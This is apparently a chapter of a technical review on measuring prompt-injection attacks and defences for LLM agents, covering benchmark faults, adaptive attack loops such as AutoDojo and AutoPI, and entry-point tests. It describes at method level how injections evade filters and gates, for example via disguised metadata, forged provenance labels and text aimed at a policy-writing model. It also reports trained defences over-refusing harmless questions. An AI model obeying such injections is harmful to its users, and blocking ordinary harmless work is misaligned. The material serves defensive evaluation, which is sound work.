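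The most serious fault was in Agent Security Bench. The agent splits each request into two sub-tasks and picks the tools it wants for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tools to the selection, even if the agent left them out. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step, ASR for undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

Zhang and colleagues' threat model lets attackers add tools to the toolkit, and the repaired version still offers those tools to the agent. The threat model doesn't cover overriding the agent's choice of tools, which gives the attacker control that a planted text wouldn't have. If the agent picks its tools before it reads any injection, however, the selection works like a tool allowlist, so the repaired figure of 9.25% may understate the risk for agents that can call any tool at any time.

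The same benchmark measures utility by whether the agent called a fixed set of tools, in any order. The tools' responses don't depend on how the agent uses them. Llama 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that any call to an attack tool sets the utility score to zero. Their figures don't fit this, because ASR and utility under attack could then not add up to more than 100%, yet both are 68.8% for undefended GPT-4o.

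AgentDojo had two faults, and the first affects the bill task used throughout these examples. The injection replaces the bill's contents, including the amount to pay, so an agent that ignores the attack still can't pay the bill. The benchmark records this as a loss of utility under attack, although no defence could have prevented it.

The second fault is that some checks require an exact change in the data. In one Slack task, the agent must send a particular person a summary of an article. The check requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails.

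With no defence, repairing both faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% but barely changed ASR, which went from 34.2% to 34.3%. The faults therefore probably had little effect on earlier AgentDojo ASR results, but utility under attack isn't comparable between the two versions. These runs used a different fixed attack from the one behind the 57.7% above, so readers need to know which attack produced any AgentDojo figure.

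Part of that rise arguably comes from a change of definition. Debenedetti and colleagues intended utility under attack to exclude runs with side effects caused by the attacker. The repaired checks look for the right content, so they can pass a run in which the agent also sent something it shouldn't have. This is reasonable if ASR counts the unwanted message, but the original and repaired versions of utility under attack then measure different things.

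The sanitiser looks less impressive on the repaired benchmark. Utility under attack was 72.6% with the sanitiser and 72.2% without it, while benign utility fell from 82.0% to 67.1%. The attack success rate was still 0.01%, so the repairs did not make the attacks harder to block.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench for future evaluations and recommend their repaired AgentDojo, with the sanitiser as a baseline. That seems right for main results. InjecAgent can still serve as a quick check that an update hasn't broken something, as long as a low score isn't taken as evidence of security.

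### Over-blocking in open-ended tasks

Even after repairs, most AgentDojo tasks are predictable. Li and colleagues count only 6 of 97 that force the agent to change its plan after reading something. In the other 91, a gate can hold the agent to its original plan with little loss, and a filter can delete every instruction it finds in the data, because the agent needs few of them.

AgentDyn takes away both shortcuts. The table gives benign utility first and then ASR:

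| Gate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% | 10.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% | 11.7% / 5.9% |

CaMeL's attack success rates of zero are not evidence of security, because it completed no tasks. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed a little over half of the tasks that the undefended agent did, and Progent completed one in eight. Each task is worth 1.7 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

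The gates fail for related reasons. Suppose the user asks the agent to make a large payment, and the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time code. The agent now has to open the inbox, which the request didn't mention. CaMeL's program was complete before the bank replied, so it has no step for this. DRIFT can revise its plan, which lets it complete some tasks that would otherwise fail. Progent can update its permissions, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning them when there were many tools. Over long tasks, these errors built up until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

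This can happen even when the user's request is fully specified. Ma and colleagues classed 18 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks as fully specified, although Li and colleagues say that every task requires replanning. Both can be true, since a user can give every detail of a payment without knowing that the bank will ask for a code.

Filters did no better. Without attacks, the four agents completed at most 1.7% of tasks with the ProtectAI filter and at most 11.7% with PIGuard, because both filters misclassified helpful instructions as injections. With PromptGuard 2, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks without attacks but only 20.8% under attack. PromptGuard 2 discards a tool's whole output when it detects an injection, so the attacker can destroy information the agent needs. The sanitiser from the audit removes only the suspicious part, and AgentDyn would be a good test of whether it also removes requests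 for one-time codes.

There are some reasons to treat the gate results cautiously. Three of AgentDyn's developers also developed DRIFT, the gate that performed best, although they do not present it as a success. CaMeL's zero may partly be because it needs extensive new policies on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped and waited. The figures therefore apply only to unattended agents, and a gate that could ask its user about the inbox might do better.

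AgentDyn is also a weak test of security, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For the table, they ran one fixed attack on older models because newer ones have probably seen it in training. On GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence, that attack succeeded in 0.4% to 5.0% of cases. Attacks tailored to the scenarios reached only 2.1% to 5.6%. An operator running a recent model can use AgentDyn to learn how much legitimate work a gate blocks, but not much about how many attacks it stops.

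### Judging semantic success

Checks on the final state of the simulated world are reliable when the harm is a wrong entry in that world. They can catch attack B if the tester has recorded the genuine account number. They miss other harms. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel whatever the user's needs. The agent books nothing, so the data doesn't change. A false summary doesn't change the data either. In the code-review attack by Choi and colleagues, the harm was that the agent reviewed something else before merging the change it was asked to review.

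Judging only the agent's reply has the opposite weakness, because the judge can record a refusal when the agent has already carried out the harmful action. Chen and colleagues found that this happened frequently with agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks.

For semantic attacks, the tester needs to write a reference answer before the run. Suppose the user wants a summary of a contract with a 90-day notice period, and a planted note gives the period as 30 days. Under the reference answer, a correct summary gives 90 days, and the attack succeeds if the summary presents 30 as the true figure. As with attack B, the reference answer should also accept a warning or a question to the user if the agent can't find the genuine figure.

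To judge whether an attack succeeded, the tester needs both the reply and the trace, the full record of what the model read and did. A reply containing "30 days" might say that one note gives 30 days but the signed contract gives 90, which is better than omitting the discrepancy. The agent might also get the figure wrong without an attack. The tester therefore checks that the planted text reached the model and that the same error is absent, or at least much rarer, in matched runs without that text. For an attack on the agent's reasons, like the code review, the trace is the main evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the real code.

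The tester still needs a way to decide whether a free-text reply presents the false figure as true. A language model can do this cheaply, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The tester can reduce this risk by withholding the poisoned document and giving the judge only the reply, the reference answer and one narrow question. Attacker text can still reach the judge if the agent copied it into the reply.

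To check the judge, people should label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. The overall agreement rate can be misleading. If 5 of 100 replies are corrupted and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but misses every corrupted reply. The tester should therefore report how many corrupted replies the judge missed and how many sound ones it flagged, using a sample with enough corrupted replies to measure the misses reliably. If two people often disagree about the same replies, the reference answer is probably too vague.

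### Auditing a benchmark before use

The choice of benchmark depends on the claim being tested. For a gate meant to stop unrequested actions, the repaired AgentDojo gives results that others can compare, and AgentDyn shows how much the gate hinders open-ended work. DTap suits an operator whose agent loads third-party tools and skills. For attack B and similar attacks, the tester will have to add cases to whichever benchmark they choose.

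Most of the faults above would have shown up in a few cheap checks, several of which need no language model at all:

1. Record the exact version, the number of cases in each application and the name of the attack. AgentDojo began with 629 cases, and the audit ran 949. The office tasks seem to account for the growth, since eight more attacker goals for 40 tasks would add exactly 320 cases. Attacks on office tasks succeed least often, so this matters. The audit's 34.2% is a plain average over four applications. Pooling all the cases at the same success rates would give about 29% with the original mix and 23% with the larger one.

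2. Check that the attack text fits the model under test. AgentDojo's standard attack addresses the model by name. Debenedetti and colleagues found that using the wrong name cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.7%, so a tester who forgets to update the name could halve the ASR by accident.

3. Fill in the attack text and confirm that the agent can still find everything the task requires. AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, but replaying it won't reveal an overwritten bill, because the sequence already contains the amount. The tester has to look for the amount in what the tools return.

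4. Run two fake agents, one that does nothing and one that calls every tool. Neither should score well on utility. The second would have exposed the scoring fault in Agent Security Bench.

5. Give the utility checks several correct solutions that differ from the expected one, such as a summary in other words or in two messages. Then give them solutions that are slightly wrong, including a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

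6. Give each attacker goal to the agent as a direct request, and confirm that the benchmark's check records the success. AgentDojo has this test built in, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted for InjecAgent lacked a detail that the tool needed, and Zhan and colleagues had to add these by hand. In DTap the test shows little about capability, because almost all agents refused the goals.

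7. For each entry point, name the person who could write there in real life. Also check that the agent has the same tools and the same freedom to choose among them with and without the attack.

8. Run a simple defence such as the sanitiser. If it already brings ASR to zero, the benchmark's fixed attacks can't show that a more elaborate architecture is any better.

9. List the attack classes that are missing, add cases for those within the claim, and read a sample of logs from both successes and failures.

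A tester who repairs a benchmark should publish the changes and run the undefended agent on both the original and repaired versions. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of a change in score comes from the defence and how much from the repair.

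## Adapting the attacks to the defence

Even a repaired benchmark uses attack texts written before the defence existed. It doesn't test the versions an attacker would write after seeing those texts fail, so the attack success rate (ASR) from a fixed attack is at best a lower bound on what a persistent attacker could achieve. The bound can be very loose, because developers can often see the published attacks while they build a defence, and sometimes train the defence on them.

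### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In the influential 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Every method repeats four steps: propose an injection, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and use them to guide the next proposal.

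The researchers carried out these steps in four ways. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to replace. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it for injections that work. A search attack has a language model modify earlier injections and keeps the best ones. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote injections by hand.

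| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | ASR above 95% for both |
| Prompt wording | RPO | ASR 98% |
| Model training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Model training | MetaSecAlign | ASR 96% |
| Model training | Circuit Breakers | ASR 100% |
| Content filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% for each |
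| Content filter | PIGuard | ASR 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | ASR 95% |

On AgentDojo's static attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) for spotlighting and repeating the request had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Ten of the twelve results concern prompt injection. The other two are for RPO and Circuit Breakers, defences that mainly address jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

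Human attackers beat all 40 challenges in the competition. On a subset of defences and scenarios that the search attack also tried, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it shows that an automated attack can fail even when a working injection exists.

The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The attackers also had many attempts at each case, so a high rate means that an attack eventually succeeded in most cases, even if most single attempts failed. As Ma and colleagues point out, none of the twelve defences is a structural gate, so the study doesn't show how well gates would resist these attacks. It is strong evidence against trusting static scores for filters, prompt wording and model training.

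### What the attacker knows and sees

An evaluator who builds an adaptive attack has to decide what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets after each attempt, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. Each decision can change the result substantially.

MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by the tool output and flags an injection. The search attack had an ASR of 76% without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code, it soon produced injections that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising, and ASR rose to 95%.

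The feedback available to attackers varies widely. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and attackers who see only the outputs. Someone attacking the bill agent from outside might see only whether the money arrived.

More feedback doesn't always make an attack stronger. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, the attacker normally received only the number of user requests an injection had hijacked. Adding which requests those were raised ASR on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when the feedback also included the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, overall ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the model rewriting the injections, which optimised the text for getting past the filter until it no longer steered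 the agent. This explanation is tentative because these are single runs, but testers would do well to try several levels of feedback and report the most successful.

An adaptive attack will also exploit a faulty success check, because the attack is optimised to pass that check. *The Attacker Moves Second* verified its attacks by hand for this reason.

### How many attempts, and when to stop

Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that show how sharply ASR rises with the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. Under adaptive attack in coding environments, the ASR for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures for the model.

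If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, or because later attempts resemble earlier ones. The formula also shows that repetition alone raises ASR. To find out what the rewriting adds, the tester can give the fixed attack the same number of attempts and compare the results.

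*The Attacker Moves Second* argues for a generous attack budget because the aim is to test whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. On this view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours isn't secure. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, also allow hundreds of attempts, but they warn that the resulting figures don't estimate real-world risk, because each failed attempt could get a real attacker caught. An operator may reasonably care about both kinds of attacker, and reporting ASR at several budgets covers both.

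These are the choices in five of the tests discussed here:

| Test | What the attacker knows | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, reinforcement learning | Evaluators write a scoring rule for each defence | The system's output and a score | 32 sessions of 5 attempts per case |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, final stage | The defence | Earlier successes and failures, and feedback from the defence | 10 rounds |
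| Ma and colleagues | The attacker's goal and the document, but not the user's request or the defence | Number of successes | 6 rounds |
| Damianakis and Psounis | The goal and the user's request, but not the defence | Success or failure, and the agent's visible transcript | Up to 601 attempts per case |
| Narisetty and colleagues | How the gate works | None | One fixed template |

A reasonable stopping rule is to set a maximum number of rounds in advance, continue while new rounds still produce new successes, and publish the ASR after every round, so that the decision to stop does not depend on whether the evaluator likes the result. In the PIGuard tests, ASR was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. It had levelled off on banking and Slack tasks by the sixth round, but most of the increase on travel tasks came later, so a tester who stopped at six would have underestimated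 the risk on those tasks.

### How AutoDojo rewrites an injection

Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo so that adaptive tests use few resources and can be repeated. The evaluator supplies an attacker goal g and a document the attacker can write in, such as the bill. The attacker may change only the injected text in that document.

Several user requests may lead the agent to the same document. Let C be that set of cases. The score of an injection x is the number of cases in which the agent carries out the goal:

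```
S_C(x) = sum over c in C of 1[the agent performs g in case c, given x]
```

If four different requests make the agent open the bill, and the planted text causes the attacker's transfer in three of them, the score is 3. Pooling the cases models an attacker who plants one text without knowing who will read it. Pooling also distinguishes an injection that works reliably from one that worked once by luck.

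The loop begins by scoring existing attacks, including AgentDojo's static one, and ranking them on a leaderboard. It then runs six rounds of three steps:

1. Diagnose. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro in the main tests, reads the five best entries and their scores. It guesses what kind of defence may be active and why some texts did better than others, then recommends a direction.
2. Rewrite. The same model writes one new injection. Usually it changes one element of a leading entry, combines two entries, or adapts the style to the surrounding document. If an approach has stalled, it has to switch to another.
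3. Score. The benchmark plants the new text, runs the defended agent on every case in C, and adds the result to the leaderboard.

After the last round, AutoDojo returns the best new injection. Nothing in the loop identifies the defence, but the injections still adapt to it because every score comes from the defended agent.

### What six rounds recovered

Ma and colleagues ran the loop against ten defences. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini over 389 attack cases:

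| Defence | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (gate) | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (gate) | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE (gate) | 6.4% | 4.4% |
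| CaMeL (gate) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had the joint best static score in the table, but after six rounds of the adaptive attack it let through more than a quarter of the attacks. PromptGuard, which had barely reduced the static attack's success rate, performed about the same as before. PIGuard ranks far ahead of ProtectAI by static ASR but behind it under the adaptive attack.

The problem persists with more capable models. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard again blocked every static injection, but AutoDojo reached an attack success rate of 8.2%, higher than the static attack achieved on that model with no defence.

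Among the gates, only DRIFT's ASR rose on this model. It went from about 10 successful cases to about 25, which are small numbers from a single run. However, DRIFT's ASR rose on all five models in the main results, so chance is a less likely explanation. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the language model that DRIFT uses to judge the agent's behaviour as it works, since wording can influence that judge. ASR didn't rise for ROPE or CaMeL, as one would expect from designs that check where an argument came from, though CaMeL completed only 26.3% of user tasks when there was no attack.

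The test was somewhat too easy for DRIFT and Progent, which both call a helper model while they run. To save money, the researchers optimised the attacks with GPT-OSS-120B as the helper, then measured ASR with GPT-4o. They acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against the deployed version could do better.

In several cases in the table, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. To isolate the effect of rewriting, AutoDojo has to return a newly written text even if one of its starting texts scored higher. A real attacker would keep the better text, so the more relevant figure for an undefended agent is at least 58.6%.

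### Escalating only when an attack fails

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the sanitiser from their benchmark audit in three stages, using each later stage only on cases where the previous one had failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that present the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes beside an obviously malicious decoy for the sanitiser to find. In the third, a language model with information about the defence rewrote the injection over ten rounds.

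They ran the same attack on PromptArmor, a filter that asks a language model to identify injected text and then deletes the matching passage. The tests used only AgentDojo's Slack tasks.

| | PromptArmor | Sanitiser |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Added by the deceptive templates | 64.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Added by adaptive rewriting | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Total ASR | 75.5% | 30.0% |

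Almost all of the drop in PromptArmor's performance came in the second stage, before any search began. Seven templates handwritten to get past filters were enough to cause it, so even testers with little money should go beyond the benchmark's own attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitiser resisted the attacks better because it rewrites the whole output and doesn't have to find the exact passage to delete.

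They also write that the sanitiser had a non-trivial ASR only in the third stage, but the 12.5 points in the second stage is also non-trivial. Both totals come from the application where attacks tend to work best, and they count a case as lost if any attempt succeeded, so they aren't comparable with a single-attempt ASR.

### Automated attackers differ as much as defences do

An adaptive attack isn't necessarily strong. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs against the target. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the best of the four reached an ASR of 23.1%, far below the 58.6% of AgentDojo's static text. Against DataFilter, the best of the four reached 5.7%, compared with 12.6% for the static text and 33.4% for AutoDojo. A developer who tested DataFilter with only one of those four could have reported an adaptive ASR below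 6%, even though AutoDojo succeeds about a third of the time.

The small budget put the earlier attacks at a disadvantage, particularly the two that train a model to write injections. When trained on their published schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, one of them substantially, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences. More computation does not always make an attack stronger, however. GCG, the best-known gradient method, can use 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token suffix. According to Ma and colleagues, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that a search using only the agent's visible behaviour outperformed GCG on AgentDojo.

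In the AutoPI study, Damianakis and Psounis also measure how many different techniques work. Their attacker uses a published taxonomy of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. For each case, it first tries AgentDojo's static text, then has a model write one short injection for every sub-technique. The same model reworks each failure up to three times, using a diagnosis from a judge model, for a maximum of 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts. A second version skips the taxonomy and only reworks the static text, with up to 601 attempts in all.

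They compared both versions with AutoDojo, with PIMiner (which builds a library of strategies in advance) and with Climbing the Hill (which trains an attacking model against increasingly resistant targets). The target in this table is Qwen3.6-35B with no added defence. The table shows three applications because AutoDojo doesn't support the office tasks.

| Attacker | ASR on three applications | Techniques that worked at least once |
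|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 24.6% | 5 of 34 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 |
| AutoPI, all techniques | 73.6% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoPI, reworking the static text | 86.9% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 96.9% | 21 |

The ASR figures were measured with roughly equal computing resources for most attackers, including training, so an attacker that needs more computation gets fewer attempts. Climbing the Hill got 41 per case, while the full version of AutoPI got 529. AutoDojo used about three times its share of computing resources and still came last of the adaptive attackers, although it had led in its own developers' comparison. The two comparisons used different targets and competitors, so both results can be right, and neither study shows which attacker is best against a given defence.

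Tests should cover many attack techniques because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use forged conversation turns. The general attacker could also have forged turns but evidently did not do so enough. A tester who knows a defence's likely weak point should therefore attack it directly instead of relying on a general search to find it.

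AutoPI's lead in breadth is less decisive than it appears in the table. AutoPI searches the same taxonomy that the researchers use to measure coverage, and coverage grows with the number of successes. With 98 successes drawn from each attacker, AutoPI covers 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner covers 20.4. PIMiner matches or beats AutoPI over the full set of cases on a measure of text diversity that ignores the taxonomy.

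Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. Out of 97 cases, the static text succeeded in 4, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in 5 each, and the full version of AutoPI in 6. The model may be resistant, or AutoPI's attacker may have been too weak, since Qwen3.6-35B wrote all of its injections and the researchers tried no stronger writer.

### The independent test of Progent

AutoDojo's loop isn't designed for any particular gate, but the attack that Narisetty and colleagues aimed at Progent's policy-writing model was. Their full results, averaged over three runs on Qwen2.5-7B, give ASR first and then utility under attack:

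| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 31.9% | 1.9% / 31.9% | 3.7% / 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% / 47.5% | 10.8% / 20.8% | 4.2% / 19.2% |
| Office | 0.0% / 56.3% | 0.0% / 28.5% | 0.0% / 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% / 45.2% | 4.2% / 27.1% | 2.6% / 25.8% |

Under the standard attack, Progent lowered utility only on Slack and office tasks, but it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

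Average ASR fell from 4.2% to 2.6% under the adaptive attack, but not in every suite. The percentages imply that banking successes rose from 4 to 8 in 216 runs, while Slack successes fell from 13 to 5 in 120. The researchers say that the rise in banking is within one standard deviation, but the rates differ by 1.8 points, which is more than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). Still, the rise is only four successes, from runs that repeat the same tasks. An attacker with both texts would use the disguised one for banking and the standard one for Slack, which gives an average of 4.8%. This figure is a better summary than 2.6% of what the two attacks can do together.

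The test has other limits besides its single small model and few tasks. The researchers left out travel tasks because the agent fell into very long loops. Their attack used knowledge of Progent's design, but they relied on a single template, never revised it after failures, and ran no gradient-based attack. They acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it has a commercial interest in gates doing well.

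### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can only try hard to break it and fail. Readers have to judge how hard the evaluators tried, which is much easier with a few additional runs.

The most useful control is to run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent. If it does worse there than the benchmark's own injection text, as the four earlier attacks did, a low score against the defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Another control is to run the attack against a defence that other people have already broken, such as spotlighting or PIGuard, because an attack that fails there is too weak to test a new defence.

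The tester should also keep the fixed attacks among the attacker's options and count a case as broken if any attack succeeds. Extra attempts raise the ASR by chance, so the undefended agent should face the same set of attacks with the same number of tries. The tester can also strengthen the attacker in stages, by allowing more rounds, using a better model to write the attacks, or giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence. If the ASR is still rising when the budget runs out, the last figure does not show the highest rate an attacker could reach.

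Someone should also try to break the defence by hand. The developers know its weaknesses best, and *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that they try this themselves and make it easy for others to do so. If the defence is a gate, the logs should show attempts at the forbidden action, because otherwise the attack has hardly tested the gate.

### Adapting the goal when the defence is a gate

AutoDojo rewrites the injected text but keeps the attacker's goal, including details such as the destination account. This tests a filter fairly, but rewording achieves little against a gate that refuses transfers to that account. An attacker who understood the gate would look for a different way to profit.

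For a gate, the search should therefore start from permitted actions that could harm the user, such as paying a known supplier for work that was never done. Each of these becomes a new goal with its own success check, and the rewriting loop can then work on it. The check has to detect the harm itself, because checking for one particular tool call would miss other ways of causing the same harm.

When a language model writes the policy, the search should score a text's influence on the policy separately from its influence on the agent, because the Progent test suggests that increasing one can reduce the other. If the attacker can write in two places, the search could also plant two texts, for example one in the bill to redirect the agent and one in an email to influence the policy. The test should use the same policy-writing model that the operator deploys.

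When a defence asks the user to approve actions, the test can use a simulated user who follows a fixed rule, such as approving a payment when the company name and amount match the bill. This is more informative than simulating a user who accepts everything, which gives the attacker nothing to optimise. The attacker can then search for misleading explanations that satisfy the rule, and people can judge the best ones in a final round.

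Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that adds attempts to forge the labels recording where data came from, along with tests for leaks through side channels. Forged labels are worth testing early against a provenance gate. If the attacker can make the bill look like one of the user's own records, the gate will accept its account number, and the attacker needs no clever wording.

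## Checking that the result holds beyond the test set

An adaptive attack changes the injection text but usually keeps the benchmark's tasks, tools and entry point. A defence can do well against such an attack and still depend on benchmark details that will be different in use. The table lists four ways this can happen, with a remedy for each.

| What the defence may depend on | How that comes about | Remedy |
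|---|---|---|
| The published injection texts | Developers train or tune on them | Sealed attacks, which the developers never see |
| The benchmark's tasks | Developers write prompts and policies with those tools in mind | Task domains kept out of development |
| A few attack techniques | The attacks used in training repeat the same tricks | Whole classes of attack kept out of development |
| The place where attack text arrives | The benchmark plants text only in tool outputs | The same attacks at a second entry point |

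Suppose developers tuned a filter for the bill agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the standard attack text in the bill file. A sealed attack would put a text they have never seen into the same file. A held-out domain might be hotel booking. If every attack they tuned on was a command, attack B (the altered account number) would belong to a held-out class. The tester would try a second entry point by moving the attack text from the file to the description of one of the agent's tools.

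### Defences that recognise wording

A model trained to resist injections learns from examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. If the attacks share a superficial feature, the model can do well in training by recognising only that feature. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using prompts that contained no attack.

They studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the model. In one test, they put two questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, one after the other in the same prompt. They then recorded how often the model refused each question:

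| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attack examples in this kind of training data often come after a genuine task, so the defended models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes second as suspect.

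In other tests, adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding a neutral technical term in the same place did not. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics missing from the training data.

All of these are errors on harmless text, so they don't measure how many attacks the defences miss. But a defence that relies on wording would presumably miss an attack worded differently, as PIGuard did when AutoDojo made an injection look like ordinary payment details. A tester can check for both errors by varying the wording and the intent separately:

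| | Worded like a published attack | Worded like ordinary content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | A demand for a transfer that first cancels all earlier instructions | A demand for a transfer laid out as payment details |
| **Harmless** | A supplier's email asking the user to ignore the last invoice, which had a mistake in it | The genuine bill |

Many benchmarks contain only attacks with suspicious wording and harmless text without it. On these, a defence that recognises attacks will get the same score as one that only recognises the wording. To tell the two defences apart, a benchmark needs attacks without suspicious wording or harmless text with it. A structural gate doesn't read the text, so it can't misjudge it by its wording, but a model that writes the gate's policy can.

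### Moving the same text to a second entry point

An attacker who supplies a tool can write in both its output and its description. The model reads the description, which covers what the tool does and how to call it, before choosing a tool. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested whether a result from one of these places holds in the other.

The researchers used AgentDojo's four applications and 13 models from six providers. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, they added the same text, byte for byte, either to the output of an attacker-controlled tool or to that tool's description. The task, the other tools and the success check stayed the same. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the four applications for some of the models:

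| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Neither tool outputs nor descriptions are more dangerous in general. In a test that used only tool outputs, GPT-5.4 would have appeared immune and GPT-4.1 would have been one of the weaker models, but GPT-4.1 would have ranked well ahead of GPT-5.4 if the test had used only descriptions.

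Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%; 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%) changed order when the text moved from tool outputs to descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so how these models rank on tool outputs is a very poor predictor of how they rank on descriptions. However, some of the reversals mean little in practice because the models scored almost the same. The interval covers only the variation between runs of these 13 models, so a different set of models could give a different figure.

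To measure how much risk a test of tool outputs alone would miss, the study also subtracted each model's rate on outputs from the higher of its two rates. The average gap was 9.1 points but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for most of the average. Without those two models, the average falls to 2.1 points. The confidence interval for the 9.1-point average is wide, from 1.6 to 21.1, because it depends on whether the sample includes models like these two.

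For most of the models, then, testing tool outputs alone would have missed little. But the exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, had looked among the safest, since they were two of only three models with an ASR below 20% on tool outputs.

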